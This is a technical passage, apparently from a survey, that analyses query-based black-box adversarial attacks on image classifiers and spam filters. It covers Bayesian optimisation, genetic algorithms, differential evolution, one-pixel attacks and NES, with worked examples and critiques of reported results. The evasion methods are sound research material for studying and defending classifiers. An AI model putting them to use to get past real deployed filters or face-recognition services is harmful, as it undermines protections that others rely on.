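Expected improvement is highest at two points, (1, 1), where the attack succeeds, and (1, −1). Both queries so far have z2 = 0, so they don't show whether to raise or lower the right tile, and the attacker has to pick one of the two points at random. If the attacker picks (1, −1), the query returns −0.5. The predicted mean at (1, 1) then rises to 0.02, its expected improvement becomes the highest in the square, and the fourth query succeeds. The attack takes three or four queries, 3.5 on average. Finite differences took four, so a model that allows for any smooth function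 gains little over a straight-line estimate when the margin is linear.

The settings of the model matter even here. With β = 2, the upper confidence bound at (−1, 1) is within 0.002 of the bound at (1, 1). With β = 3, the search would go to the left-hand corners, where the margin is far below zero. Doubling the length scale changes the prediction at (1, 1) to a mean of −0.18 with a deviation of only 0.47.

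The prior mean also affects the search, because setting it to zero amounts to assuming that every distant, untried point is close to succeeding. Attackers therefore usually rescale the observed margins or fit a constant mean. An attacker with a surrogate classifier can use the surrogate's loss to set the prior mean. Theorists have derived a regret bound for this approach, which is a limit on how far the search falls short of the best possible value.

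### From a spam filter to ImageNet

*Bayesian Optimization for Black Box Evasion of Machine Learning Systems* (2017), a project at Imperial College London, was an early application of the method to adversarial examples. Suya, Tian and colleagues attacked spam filters in *Query-limited Black-box Attacks to Classifiers* (2017). Their dataset described each of 4,601 emails by 57 numbers, and they used the 55 continuous ones. The attack changed these numbers directly, kept the sum of the absolute changes within a limit, and did not write an email to match. It used the upper confidence bound to lower the filter's probability for the original label.

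With C = 10, the attack on a neural network took 16 queries on average, against more than 400 for random guessing. Suya and colleagues stopped Bayesian optimisation after 50 queries but counted each failure as 500, so an average of 16 means that at most about 3% of runs failed. This made the comparison fair to random guessing, but random guessing was a weak baseline because it drew independent points near the cost limit and ignored the results of earlier queries. The random search used as a baseline in later image attacks does use earlier results.

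Shukla, Willmott and colleagues (2019), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization*, applied the method to ImageNet. They used the standard setup (Matérn-5/2 kernel, expected improvement, five random starting queries) to search over a grid of tiles with 48 to 972 unknowns. They enlarged each perturbation to full size by copying values, then clipped it to the ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. The attack covered 10,000 images on each of three networks with a budget of 200 queries, far below the customary 10,000.

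The strongest competing method was the parsimonious attack, a discrete search that decides where to add ε and where to subtract it. In the last column below, each failure counts as 200 queries.

| Network | Attack | Success rate | Mean queries, successes only | Mean queries, failures charged at the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Bandit, tiles | 56.6% | 44 | 112 |
| ResNet-50 | Parsimonious | 72.3% | 79 | 113 |
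| ResNet-50 | Bayesian optimisation | 74.2% | 17 | 64 |
| Inception v3 | Bandit, tiles | 66.4% | 40 | 94 |
| Inception v3 | Parsimonious | 70.8% | 80 | 115 |
| Inception v3 | Bayesian optimisation | 81.6% | 13 | 47 |
| VGG16 | Bandit, tiles | 62.1% | 45 | 104 |
| VGG16 | Parsimonious | 60.2% | 84 | 130 |
| VGG16 | Bayesian optimisation | 63.0% | 22 | 88 |

Shukla and colleagues report that their attack needs up to 80% fewer queries, which is about right if only successes count. With failures included, it uses 32% to 59% fewer queries than the parsimonious attack. That is still a large reduction, but Shukla and colleagues used separate images to tune the grid for their own attack, while the other attacks ran with their published settings. NES had the lowest success rates, at 15% to 20%. It sends its queries in batches of 100, so a budget of 200 allows only two steps.

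The statistical model's contribution is less clear. The median successful attack took 6 queries on all three networks. The published algorithm makes five random queries first and checks for success only from the sixth, so 6 is the lowest count it can report. At least half of the successes therefore came on the first query selected using the model, and some of the random queries may already have succeeded unnoticed.

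Those random queries were also stronger than they might seem. Their values were drawn from a standard normal distribution, where about 96% of values exceed 0.05 in absolute value. If the code followed this description, clipping turned nearly every tile into +ε or −ε, so the attack began with random corners of the search space, much as Square Attack begins with random stripes. Shukla and colleagues also found that other acquisition functions worked equally well, including the predicted mean alone, which gives no weight to uncertainty. Both points suggest that the tiles and corners account for much of the attack's success, but only a test with random corners at all 200 queries would show whether they do.

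Bayesian optimisation lost its advantage above 1,000 queries, where both the parsimonious attack and the bandit attack succeeded more often. A follow-up, *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020), addressed targets that return only labels.

### Additive models and the size of the grid

In *BayesOpt Adversarial Attack*, Ru, Cobb and colleagues (2020) tackled targeted attacks, which are harder. They noted that Gaussian-process searches usually handle at most about 20 unknowns, and made two changes to handle more.

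The first was an additive model, which splits the unknowns into groups and assumes the margin is a sum of functions, one per group. The two-tile margin has exactly this form. Suppose the attacker has queried (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), with margins −0.8, −0.2 and −0.5. For any additive function, the value at (1, 1) must be −0.2 − 0.5 + 0.8 = 0.1, so an additive Gaussian process predicts the successful margin with no uncertainty. The ordinary squared-exponential model, fitted to the same three margins, predicts −0.13 with a standard deviation of 0.63.

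Nobody knows which unknowns belong together on a real image, so every 40 queries Ru and colleagues drew 20 random groupings and kept the one with the highest marginal likelihood. They could then maximise the acquisition function separately within each group and combine the results into one query.

Their other change was to choose the grid size from the data. They converted the past queries to each candidate grid, fitted a Gaussian process to each version and kept the grid with the highest marginal likelihood. This measure rewards a close fit but penalises a model flexible enough to fit almost anything, so it does not automatically favour the finest grid. The comparison needs no extra queries. In a trial on five CIFAR-10 images, the best grid size varied from image to image.

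Ru and colleagues ran 450 attacks on CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 1,000 queries each, and 50 attacks on ImageNet images with a budget of 2,000 each. Both sets used an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. Their closest competitor was GenAttack, a genetic algorithm that also works under an ℓ∞ limit. The averages below count each failed attack as using its full query budget.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, success rate | CIFAR-10, mean queries | ImageNet, success rate | ImageNet, mean queries |
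|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, fixed grid | 72% | 417 | 16% | 1,877 |
| Standard model, grid chosen from data | 87% | 334 | 32% | 1,660 |
| Additive model, fixed grid | 87% | 323 | 60% | 1,524 |
| GenAttack | 68% | 544 | 12% | 1,912 |

On 50 ImageNet images, the standard model on a fixed grid succeeded on 8 (16%) and GenAttack on 6 (12%). The additive model succeeded on 30 (60%), so the assumption about structure mattered much more on these images than the use of Bayesian optimisation itself. GenAttack needed 4,711 queries to reach 60%, about 2.4 times as many as the additive attack's 1,985.

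It is not obvious why the additive model helped so much, since splitting the ImageNet grid's 6,912 unknowns into 27 groups still left 256 per group, far above the usual 20. Perhaps margins are close to linear over such small perturbations. A linear function is additive under every grouping, so even a random grouping would be correct.

### What limits the method

The computation needed to fit the model grows with the cube of the number of queries, n, because predictions require solving a system of n equations in n unknowns. A single fit takes 125,000 times as much computation with 10,000 queries as with 200. Each trial setting of the length scales also requires solving the system again. Ru and colleagues refitted the model every five queries and tried 5,000 combinations of length scales each time. They acknowledge that their attack needs more computing than most alternatives and recommend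 it for cases where queries cost much more than computing.

In *GRAPE*, Suwandi and Yin (2026) measured this computing time on a current workstation. Standard Bayesian optimisation spent 1.14 seconds per query on fitting the model and choosing the next point, and an attack on one handwritten digit took about 30 minutes, compared with 51 seconds for random guessing. This would barely slow an attacker on Azure Face's free tier, where the rate limit already imposes a wait of three seconds per query. But at 30 minutes per image, a researcher would need about 200 days to test 10,000 images on one machine.

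The model also predicts poorly when there are many unknowns. Two random points in a box with sides from −1 to 1 have an average squared distance of 2d/3 in d dimensions. With a length scale of 1, the squared-exponential kernel at that distance is 0.51 for d = 2 but about one in nine million for d = 48, the smallest grid that Shukla and colleagues tried on ImageNet. The prediction at a new random point is then essentially the prior, unchanged by the attacker's queries. Making the length scale grow with the square root of d avoids this, but this means assuming that the margin changes slowly.

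If the model uses one length scale for all unknowns, however long it is, and a constant prior mean, its predicted margin rises fastest along a weighted sum of the vectors from the current point to past queries. After 200 random queries on a grid of 972 unknowns, that direction would have a cosine of at most about 0.45 with the true gradient on the grid, because the k/d rule that limits gradient estimates from random directions applies here too. To do better, the model needs a correct assumption about the margin, such as that it is additive or depends mainly on a few unknowns.

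Gibson and colleagues measured how poor the predictions can be on three artificial test functions with 100 unknowns. They defined the highest 5% of values as successes and used 650 queries to learn where the successes lay. They scored the predictions by F1, which combines the share of successes found with the share of positive predictions that are correct, and equals 1 when there are no errors of either kind. Their uncorrected model scored 0.16, 0.003 and 0.10. They also tried setting aside 50 of the 650 queries to train a second model on the first one's errors. Subtracting the predicted error raised the scores to 0.32, 0.29 and 0.46. These scores are still low, but an attacker who needs only one success can manage with much less accurate predictions than an auditor who wants to find every success.

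The acquisition function is also hard to maximise. The attacker can compute its gradient, but the function can have many peaks and be almost flat far from past queries. Suya and colleagues used an algorithm that repeatedly divides the box into smaller boxes. They had to recentre the search on the original email because it otherwise struggled to find any point within a small limit on changes. Shukla and colleagues used gradient ascent and accepted an approximate maximum. Ru and colleagues note that the computation needed to find the maximum to a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of unknowns, which is another reason for their small groups.

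### Local search with a model of the gradient

Recent high-dimensional methods often model the region around the current best point rather than the whole space. TuRBO (2019) fits its models inside boxes that expand after successful steps and shrink after failures. Other methods use the Gaussian process to predict the gradient. If the margin follows a smooth enough Gaussian process, its slope in any direction is also normally distributed, so ordinary queries are enough to predict the slope in every direction, with an error bar.

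GRAPE, which Suwandi and Yin published in August 2026, alternates between two stages. It first makes five queries near the current point, each chosen to reduce the total variance of the predicted gradient as much as possible. The variance depends on where a query is made but not on its result, so the attacker can compute this reduction exactly before querying. GRAPE then takes up to 30 steps, each using one query, and updates the model after every step.

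Its main novelty is how it chooses the direction of a step. An earlier method, MPD, picks the direction most likely to improve the loss. Suwandi and Yin object that this ignores the size of the improvement. A slope of 2 with a deviation of 1 and a slope of 0.2 with a deviation of 0.1 both have a 97.7% chance of being positive, although the first is ten times as steep. GRAPE instead picks the direction with the largest expected slope, given that the slope is positive:

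μ + σ·φ(μ/σ)/Φ(μ/σ)

where μ and σ are the mean and deviation of the margin's slope in that direction. The two directions above score 2.05 and 0.21.

This rule ignores how likely the step is to fail. A direction whose slope has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 scores 0.80, which is higher than the score of a slope known to be 0.7, even though it would lower the margin half the time. Taking such risks may help early on, when every prediction is uncertain, but each failed step still uses a query.

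Suwandi and Yin tested GRAPE on untargeted attacks against two small classifiers, one for MNIST handwritten digits and one for CIFAR-10. They averaged query counts over ten runs.

| Method | MNIST, 784 unknowns, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 1,024 unknowns, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 1,971 | 3,222 |
| Standard Bayesian optimisation | 1,589 | 2,563 |
| TuRBO | 1,143 | 1,239 |
| MPD | 827 | 1,338 |
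| NEST-BO, which also models curvature | 719 | 1,123 |
| GRAPE | 216 | 341 |

On both tasks, GRAPE used less than a third as many queries as the next-best method. But the tasks are small and the perturbations large. On CIFAR-10, ε = 0.2 lets each value change by up to 51 of 255 brightness steps, four times the limit that Ru and colleagues used. GRAPE was compared only with other forms of Bayesian optimisation and random guessing, so the results do not show whether it outperforms Square Attack or even random perturbations that set every value to −ε or ε. The random guessing drew values uniformly between −ε and ε, so on average it used only half the permitted change.

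Part of the gap to MPD also comes from the step size, since GRAPE's steps were ten times as long as MPD's. When Suwandi and Yin shortened GRAPE's steps to the same length, its count on MNIST rose from 216 to 392, or from about a quarter of MPD's 827 to about half.

The mean and standard deviation reported for random guessing on MNIST, 1,971 and 498 queries, cannot both be right. The budget was 2,000 queries and failures were counted as the full budget, so a mean of 1,971 over ten runs limits the standard deviation to about 90. The error affects only the weakest of the competing methods, but a repeat on ImageNet with a tighter ε would be more informative than the size of the lead reported here.

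### Other attacks called Bayesian

Some attacks use Bayesian statistics without modelling the target's loss. *BruSLeAttack* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2024) limits the number of pixels that may change, but not the size of each change. It generates one image of random colours and searches for a small set of its pixels to copy into the original. A Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities, describes how much each pixel seems to matter. The attack updates this distribution after each query, and tends to keep the influential pixels and swap the others. In one example, changing 80 pixels, or 0.16% of the image, made ResNet-50 classify a minibus as a warplane. The attack has no Gaussian process or acquisition function, and its search, which keeps good parts and replaces the rest, is closer to an evolutionary algorithm.

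Bayesian Attack is a transfer attack. *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) replaces the single surrogate classifier with a probability distribution over its parameters. The attacker draws several versions of the classifier from this distribution and looks for a perturbation that fools them on average, in the hope that it will also fool an unseen target. The same group's extended version, *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks*, also adds random variation to the input, because different models may preprocess the same image differently. Both versions model uncertainty about which classifier the target resembles, whereas Bayesian optimisation models uncertainty about the target's margin at perturbations the attacker has not yet tried.

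## Genetic algorithms and differential evolution

Evolutionary algorithms keep a set of candidate perturbations, called the population, and make new candidates by altering and combining the better ones. They do not fit a model to the margins they observe. Each round of replacement is called a generation. A candidate's fitness is what the search tries to increase, usually the margin or something close to it, so evaluating each new candidate requires one query.

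A genetic algorithm, the best-known kind of evolutionary algorithm, makes each new candidate in three steps. Selection draws two parents from the population, with better odds for fitter candidates. Crossover builds a child by taking some values from one parent and the rest from the other. Mutation then makes a small random change to some of the child's values. Square Attack is in effect a genetic algorithm with a population of one and no crossover, only mutation. A larger population makes crossover possible and may stop the search from getting stuck in one place, but it uses more queries per generation. Natural evolution strategies and CMA-ES, two related methods, keep a probability distribution over perturbations instead of a list.

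### When crossover helps

In the two-tile example, the parents (1, −0.2) and (0.1, 1) have margins of −0.26 and −0.44. If the child takes each value from either parent with equal probability, four results are equally likely. Two are copies of the parents, and the third, (0.1, −0.2), has a margin of −0.80. The fourth, (1, 1), combines the one good tile from each parent and succeeds with a margin of 0.10, even though neither parent was close to success.

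This works because the tiles' effects on the margin are additive. The value 1 in the left tile contributes 0.6 to the margin whatever the right tile holds, so it is as useful in the child as in the parent. Additivity also means that the two mixed children's margins sum to −0.70, as the parents' do, so crossover only spreads the margins out and leaves their average unchanged. Any progress comes from selection keeping the better child.

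Now suppose that the tiles interact, and the margin is

f(z) = 0.6·z1 + 0.3·z2 − 0.6·z1·z2 − 0.8

The parents now have margins of −0.14 and −0.50, and the child (1, 1) has −0.50, the same as the worse parent. The attack succeeds at (1, −1), which no mixture of these parents can reach. A high value in the right tile helped the second parent only because its left tile was close to zero.

The example also makes crossover look more effective than it is on a real image, because it has only two tiles. If the parents differ on m tiles, the child takes the better value on all of them with probability 1/2^m, which is about one in a million for 20 tiles. A typical child gets the better value on about half the tiles and scores near its parents' average, so crossover on a real image can only make gradual progress.

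### One generation of GenAttack

*GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) applied a genetic algorithm to targeted attacks under an ℓ∞ limit of ε. The population has only six members, each of which starts as the original image plus uniform random noise between −ε and ε. In a trial on 20 images, larger populations needed fewer generations but more queries.

1. Query every new member. Its fitness is the log-probability of the target class minus the log of the other classes' total probability. If the model assigns the fittest member to the target class, stop.
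2. Copy the fittest member unchanged into the next generation, so that the best result so far is never lost.
3. For each of the other five places, draw two parents. The probability of drawing a member is proportional to e^(F/τ), where F is its fitness and τ is a setting that controls how strongly selection favours the best.
4. Build a child by taking each pixel value from one parent or the other, with a bias towards the fitter parent.
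5. With probability ρ, add noise to a value, drawn uniformly between −α·ε and α·ε. Clip the result to the ε-ball.

The published formula for the bias in step 4 has an error. Each value comes from the first parent with probability F1/(F1 + F2), but fitness is negative until the target class has more than half of the total probability. With fitnesses of −2 and −6, the better parent would supply only a quarter of the values. Using the selection weights from step 3 instead would give the intended bias.

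On ImageNet, the mutation settings adapt as the attack runs:

ρ = max(0.1, 0.5 × 0.9^k) and α = max(0.15, 0.4 × 0.9^k)

The counter k rises by one each time the best fitness goes 100 generations without improving. Large mutations make fast progress at first but later tend to spoil good candidates, so the attack makes mutations rarer and smaller when it stalls. The attack must stall 16 times, for a total of at least 1,600 generations without progress, before ρ falls to its minimum. The median successful attack lasted only about 2,000 generations, so most runs probably finished with ρ still above the minimum.

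### 237 times fewer queries than ZOO

Alzantot and colleagues report that their genetic algorithm, GenAttack, needs 237 times fewer queries on ImageNet than ZOO, an earlier score-based attack. They attacked Inception v3 on 100 images with random target classes and ε = 0.05. Their "baseline" is GenAttack without the reduced search space or adaptive mutation.

| Attack | Success rate | Median queries, successes only |
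|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 18% | 2,611,456 |
| Genetic algorithm, baseline | 100% | 97,493 |
| GenAttack | 100% | 11,081 |

The medians give a ratio of 236. If anything, this understates the gap, because it leaves out the 82 images on which ZOO failed.

*ZOO* (2017) was a weak baseline for query efficiency, though. It relies on finite differences, which take two queries per pixel value. A full gradient would take far too many queries, so it estimates the slope for only 128 values at a time. Its stated aim was to match a white-box attack's success rate and distortion in a reasonable time, rather than to save queries.

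GenAttack has little advantage over NES, which changes all values at once. Alzantot and colleagues report a median of 14,737 queries for NES, so GenAttack used 25% fewer. Ilyas and colleagues had reported 11,550 for NES on the same kind of task, which is within 5% of GenAttack's figure, although the images and targets differed. The baseline genetic algorithm needed more than six times as many queries as NES. GenAttack therefore owes its competitive result to the smaller search space and adaptive mutation, but the published comparison does not separate their effects.

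GenAttack has a clearer advantage over ZOO when the target model rounds or compresses its input. ZOO's finite differences rely on tiny changes, which rounding can erase, while GenAttack compares candidates that differ by much more. When the target reduced the number of brightness levels in each image, GenAttack succeeded on 95% of ImageNet images and ZOO on 8%. With JPEG compression, the figures were 89% and 0%, but GenAttack was allowed three times its usual ε.

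### Differential evolution and the one-pixel attack

Differential evolution takes the size and direction of its steps from the population itself. To make a rival for member i, it picks three other members at random and computes

x_new = x_r1 + F·(x_r2 − x_r3)

Here F is a fixed scale factor, often 0.5. The new candidate replaces member i only if it is fitter. Because the steps are scaled differences between members, they are long while the population is spread out and shrink as it converges, without any schedule.

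In the two-tile example, suppose the three members are (0.6, 0.7), (0.9, 0.5) and (0.1, −0.1). Half the difference between the last two is (0.4, 0.3), and adding it to the first gives (1, 1), which succeeds. If the last two had been drawn in the opposite order, the result would have been (0.2, 0.4), with a margin of −0.56. Both orders are equally likely, so the method again relies on selection to reject the worse candidates.

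Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, used differential evolution to find a single pixel whose colour change alters the model's answer. Each candidate has five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its red, green and blue values. The colour may change by any amount. The population has 400 members and evolves for up to 100 generations, with F = 0.5 and no crossover. The update printed in the paper has a plus sign between x_r2 and x_r3, which must be a misprint, because with F = 0.5 a plus sign would on average double every coordinate and push many candidates off the edge of the picture.

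The attack succeeded on 22.6% to 35.2% of images from the standard CIFAR-10 test set, depending on the network, and on 16.0% of ImageNet images against AlexNet, an older network. The often-quoted rates of 64% to 73% come from a version of CIFAR-10 whose images already contained blurring, rotation and random bad pixels. On that version, Su and colleagues ran nine targeted attacks on each image, one for each wrong class, and counted an untargeted success if any of them worked. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) kept the same search settings but counted only attacks on images the model had classified correctly.

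One-pixel attacks show how fragile the classifiers are, but a full run takes about 40,000 queries. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so trying every pixel in each of the eight most extreme colours would take 8,192. That systematic search would miss successes that need an intermediate colour, but it is a natural baseline for an image this small. On a 227 by 227 image it would take over 400,000 queries, so an evolutionary search makes more sense. The settings were also a first attempt, as *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) points out. They used a constant F and no crossover, which left the other variants of differential evolution untested. According to the survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026), later work has used the method to map which regions of an image are vulnerable to a one-pixel change. The survey also covers evolutionary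 attacks on graphs and malware detectors.

### EvoBA and QuEry Attack

*EvoBA* (Ilie, Popescu and Stefanescu, 2021) uses no crossover and keeps only one parent. In each generation, it picks a random pixel, makes several children that each give that pixel a different random colour, and keeps the child with the lowest probability for the true class, even if that child is worse than the parent. On CIFAR-10, it tried 30 colours per pixel, and the average attack took 178.6 queries and changed about six pixels.

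Ilie and colleagues compared EvoBA with SimBA, an attack by Guo and colleagues. Both attacks always succeeded on the same CIFAR-10 network, where SimBA averaged 206.5 queries. But the comparison used only 50 images for SimBA and 2,000 for EvoBA, so the 14% gap in queries may be due to chance. On ImageNet, EvoBA averaged 1,242 queries over 50 images, against a published 1,283 for the better version of SimBA. EvoBA's perturbations were about twice as large in the ℓ2 norm, which SimBA tries to keep small. The two attacks solve different problems, and these figures do not establish that either search is better.

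Ilie and colleagues also tested a simpler attack that recolours many random pixels at once and starts over after each failure. With a budget below 112 queries, it succeeded on more CIFAR-10 images than EvoBA did. Its success rate levelled off at 69.5%, so keeping good changes, as EvoBA does, helped mainly on the harder images.

QuEry Attack uses a full genetic algorithm with a population of 70. Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper (2022), in *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances*, took its striped starting pattern and square-shaped changes from Square Attack. QuEry Attack's crossover lays out each parent's pixels in a row, picks two positions and swaps the pixels between them. If the pixels run row by row, this exchanges a horizontal band and leaves most local patterns intact, whereas GenAttack's crossover mixes neighbouring values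 from both parents.

Lapid and colleagues compared QuEry Attack with Square Attack on 200 images per dataset. On ImageNet with ε = 6/255, the hardest setting they tried, both succeeded on at least 99% of images. They were nearly tied on median queries, with QuEry Attack using 276 to Square Attack's 263 on Inception v3, 211 to 248 on ResNet-50, and 77 to 86 on VGG16. On CIFAR-10 with the same ε, QuEry Attack had a higher success rate on two of three networks, by 12 and 7 percentage points, and a lower one on the third.

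With ε = 24/255 on ImageNet, QuEry Attack's median was 1 query, so the stripes alone usually succeeded before any evolution. Square Attack's median was 5, but its first query should succeed about as often as QuEry Attack's, so the gap probably comes from differences in implementation or query counting. A run without crossover would have shown whether the population adds anything to the stripes and squares, but Lapid and colleagues don't report one.

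### Seven methods without knowledge of images

Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, tested general-purpose methods without any of these borrowed ideas. They ran a genetic algorithm, four versions of differential evolution (DE, JADE, SADE and SHADE) and two other population methods, Grey Wolf Optimizer and INFO. Each method searched all pixel values directly, with default settings, a population of 500 and up to 500 generations. The objective rewarded a low probability for the true class and penalised the squared ℓ2 norm of the perturbation, weighted by α.

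The results below are for ε = 0.1 and α = 0.1. The "first success" columns give the published averages over successful runs.

| Method | CIFAR-10, success rate | CIFAR-10, first success | ImageNet, success rate | ImageNet, first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 61.0% | 11.2 | 90% | 4.5 |
| DE | 59.7% | 14.9 | 80% | 1.7 |
| JADE | 50.6% | 8.9 | 80% | 7.0 |
| SHADE | 40.3% | 6.3 | 80% | 14.2 |
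| SADE | 37.7% | 11.8 | 80% | 16.5 |
| Grey Wolf | 32.5% | 16.4 | 90% | 5.5 |
| INFO | 26.0% | 1.1 | 50% | 1.0 |

Zarzecki and Arabas define "first success" as a number of queries, but their figures make sense only as numbers of generations. With α = 0, nearly every entry is exactly 1.0 with no variation. If the unit were queries, every successful run behind those entries would have succeeded on its first perturbation, and none on any of the other 499 in the same generation. If the unit is generations, 1.0 means a success within the first 500 or so perturbations, and the genetic algorithm's 11.2 on CIFAR-10 means about 5,600 queries. With α = 0, the later generations therefore achieved almost nothing.

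These are poor results for such a large ε and a limit of about 250,000 queries per run. In tests by Lapid and colleagues, Square Attack succeeded on nearly every ImageNet image at a slightly smaller ε, with a median of 5 queries, although against other networks. The genetic algorithm may have done poorly because, even after several generations, it used little more than half of the permitted change. On CIFAR-10, its successful perturbations had a root-mean-square change of 0.057 per value, compared with 0.058 for uniform random noise between −0.1 and 0.1, and 0.1 for a perturbation at a corner of the ε-box, as in Square Attack.

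The ranking of the seven methods is uncertain because they appear to have been tested on few images. The success rates are all multiples of 1/77 on CIFAR-10 and 1/20 on ImageNet, which implies 77 and 20 images, so the difference between 80% and 90% on ImageNet is two images.

Zarzecki and Arabas also argue that the attack problem has many local optima, points that no small change improves. That would favour population-based methods, since a search with a single candidate can get stuck at one of these points. As evidence, they ran a local search that raises randomly chosen pixel values until the model errs, then shrinks each change as far as it can. Repeated runs on the same image with different random seeds ended at different perturbations.

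The same would happen if the margin's only local optimum were the global one. In the two-tile example, one run could end near (1, 0.67) and another near (0.83, 1). Both points are on the edge of the same triangle of successful attacks, and shrinking either tile alone would make the attack fail. The search stops at different points because it changes one value at a time. A neural network's margin may well have many local optima, but this test cannot show whether it does.

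### Crossover along curves

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *MoCo-EA*, argue that ordinary crossover wastes queries because mixing pixels from two good parents breaks up their patterns. Their method connects parents δ1 and δ2 with a Bézier curve, a smooth curve bent by a control point δc:

B(t) = (1 − t)²·δ1 + 2t(1 − t)·δc + t²·δ2, for t from 0 to 1

The curve's control point starts midway between the parents. The method moves it to raise the model's loss at three points along the curve, then takes the best points from the two halves of the curve as children. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the method used 628 queries on average and had a 100% success rate, compared with 12,329 queries and 93.3% for an ordinary genetic algorithm.

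However, moving the control point requires the target model's gradient, and Kim and colleagues state that they assume white-box access. Their query count includes only forward evaluations, but with a population of 30, each generation also computes 225 gradients. Estimating these gradients by finite differences on a CIFAR-10 image would take about 690,000 queries. The comparison therefore measures the value of having gradients, and the saving does not carry over to a black-box attack.

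The results are still relevant to how crossover works. Kim and colleagues also tried straight lines between two successful perturbations of the same ImageNet image, and between 97.6% and 100% of the points along them still fooled the model, depending on the norm. Straight lines failed often only when one perturbation had to fool two different images, so an ordinary attack on one image hardly needs the curve to keep the points between two successes adversarial. Averaging two perturbations differs from swapping their pixels, so this does not directly test the claim about broken patterns. An attack that stops at its first success also never has two successful parents to combine. Whether crossover saves it queries depends on how often two failures produce a success, which lines between successes cannot measure.

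## Evolution strategies and their distribution of perturbations

An evolution strategy keeps a probability distribution over perturbations, called the search distribution, rather than a list of perturbations as a genetic algorithm does. In every round, it draws new perturbations from this distribution and uses the query results to shift the distribution's centre and, in some methods, change its width and shape. Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel introduced evolution strategies in the 1960s and 1970s as a way to keep the best individuals and mutate them slightly. Later versions also adapted how they mutated individuals, and *Integer Natural Evolution Strategies* (2026) treats this adaptation as the defining feature of the family.

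Attacks on image classifiers mostly use two evolution strategies. Natural evolution strategies (NES), as used on images, move only the centre of the distribution. Covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) also adapts the distribution's width and shape.

### The NES gradient estimate

Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Evolution Strategies*, replaced the hand-designed update rules of earlier evolution strategies with gradient ascent on the parameters of the search distribution. In 2018 Ilyas and colleagues used the simplest case for their attacks, a normal distribution with centre μ and a fixed standard deviation σ in every direction. The search maximises the average margin of the perturbations it draws:

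J(μ) = E[f(μ + σu)], where u is a vector of independent standard normal values

J is a blurred version of the margin f. The attacker can't differentiate f, but the gradient of J needs only values of f. To see this, write the average as an integral of f(z)·π(z) over all perturbations z, where π is the density of the normal distribution. The centre μ appears only in π, so differentiating with respect to μ leaves f untouched. Since ∇π = π·∇log π, the result is again an average over the search distribution:

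∇J(μ) = E[f(z)·∇log π(z)]

For a normal distribution, ∇log π(z) is (z − μ)/σ², which equals u/σ. The attacker can therefore estimate the gradient by querying random perturbations, multiplying each random vector u by the resulting margin, and averaging the products.

Taken literally, this estimate is very noisy. In the two-tile example the margin at the start is −0.8, so each sample contributes −0.8·u/σ as well as the useful information about the slope. With σ = 0.02, that first term has a standard deviation of 40 for each tile, while the slopes are 0.6 and 0.3. Averaging it down to 0.1 would take 160,000 queries. Ilyas and colleagues avoid the problem by querying each random vector in both directions. With k pairs, the estimate is

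g = (1/(2kσ))·Σ [f(μ + σuᵢ) − f(μ − σuᵢ)]·uᵢ

and the subtraction cancels the constant.

### Five queries on two tiles

Take σ = 0.1 and the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), starting from the unaltered image.

| Query | Point | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.1, 0.1) | −0.71 |
| 2 | (−0.1, −0.1) | −0.89 |
| 3 | (0.1, −0.1) | −0.77 |
| 4 | (−0.1, 0.1) | −0.83 |

The first pair gives a slope of 0.18/0.2 = 0.9 along (1, 1), and the second gives 0.06/0.2 = 0.3 along (1, −1). Multiplying each slope by its direction gives (0.9, 0.9) and (0.3, −0.3), which average to (0.6, 0.3), the exact gradient. The attack then keeps only the signs and moves each tile as far as the limit allows. The fifth query, at (1, 1), has a margin of 0.1 and succeeds.

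Changing one tile at a time also took four queries, so NES saves no queries in two dimensions. The exact answer also depends on choosing two perpendicular directions of equal length. A single pair of queries along a random direction u gets both signs right only when the two components of u have the same sign, which happens half the time. NES is useful only when there are too many unknowns to query one by one.

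### Why real images are harsher

On Inception v3, Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries (25 pairs) for each gradient estimate in 268,203 dimensions. By the k/d rule for random directions, such an estimate has a cosine of about 0.01 with the true gradient. If the gradient's values are roughly normally distributed, about 50.3% of the estimate's signs are right.

Each step moves every pixel value by 0.01 according to these signs, then clips the result to the ε-ball. On a linear margin, such a step gains about 1% as much as a step with every sign correct. The median targeted attack took 11,550 queries, or 231 steps, which together would gain little more than two fully correct steps. This rough calculation ignores clipping and momentum (a running average of successive estimates), but it suggests why the attack works, since an attacker with the true gradient often needs only a few steps.

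*Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies* (2012) reuses earlier samples that are still plausible under the updated distribution. This would save few queries in the attack by Ilyas and colleagues, who set σ to 0.001. One step moves each pixel value by ten standard deviations, so the old samples fall far outside the new distribution.

A σ this small also makes the attack vulnerable to rounding, as ZOO is. If the attacker must upload ordinary image files, rounding to 256 brightness levels would erase the noise on about 95% of a photograph's values. The attacker then needs a larger σ, which blurs the margin more.

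### Evolutionary algorithm or gradient estimator?

Ilyas and colleagues describe their method as finite differences along random Gaussian directions, and consider it closer to traditional gradient-based techniques than to evolutionary algorithms. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) supports this view with a proof that the evolution-strategies and finite-difference gradient estimates differ only by random noise, which vanishes as the number of samples grows. The way the attack uses its queries also supports it. In a genetic algorithm, every query tests a candidate that might succeed. Here, the 50 samples are nearly identical to the current image because σ = 0.001, and the attack uses them only to estimate the gradient before discarding them.

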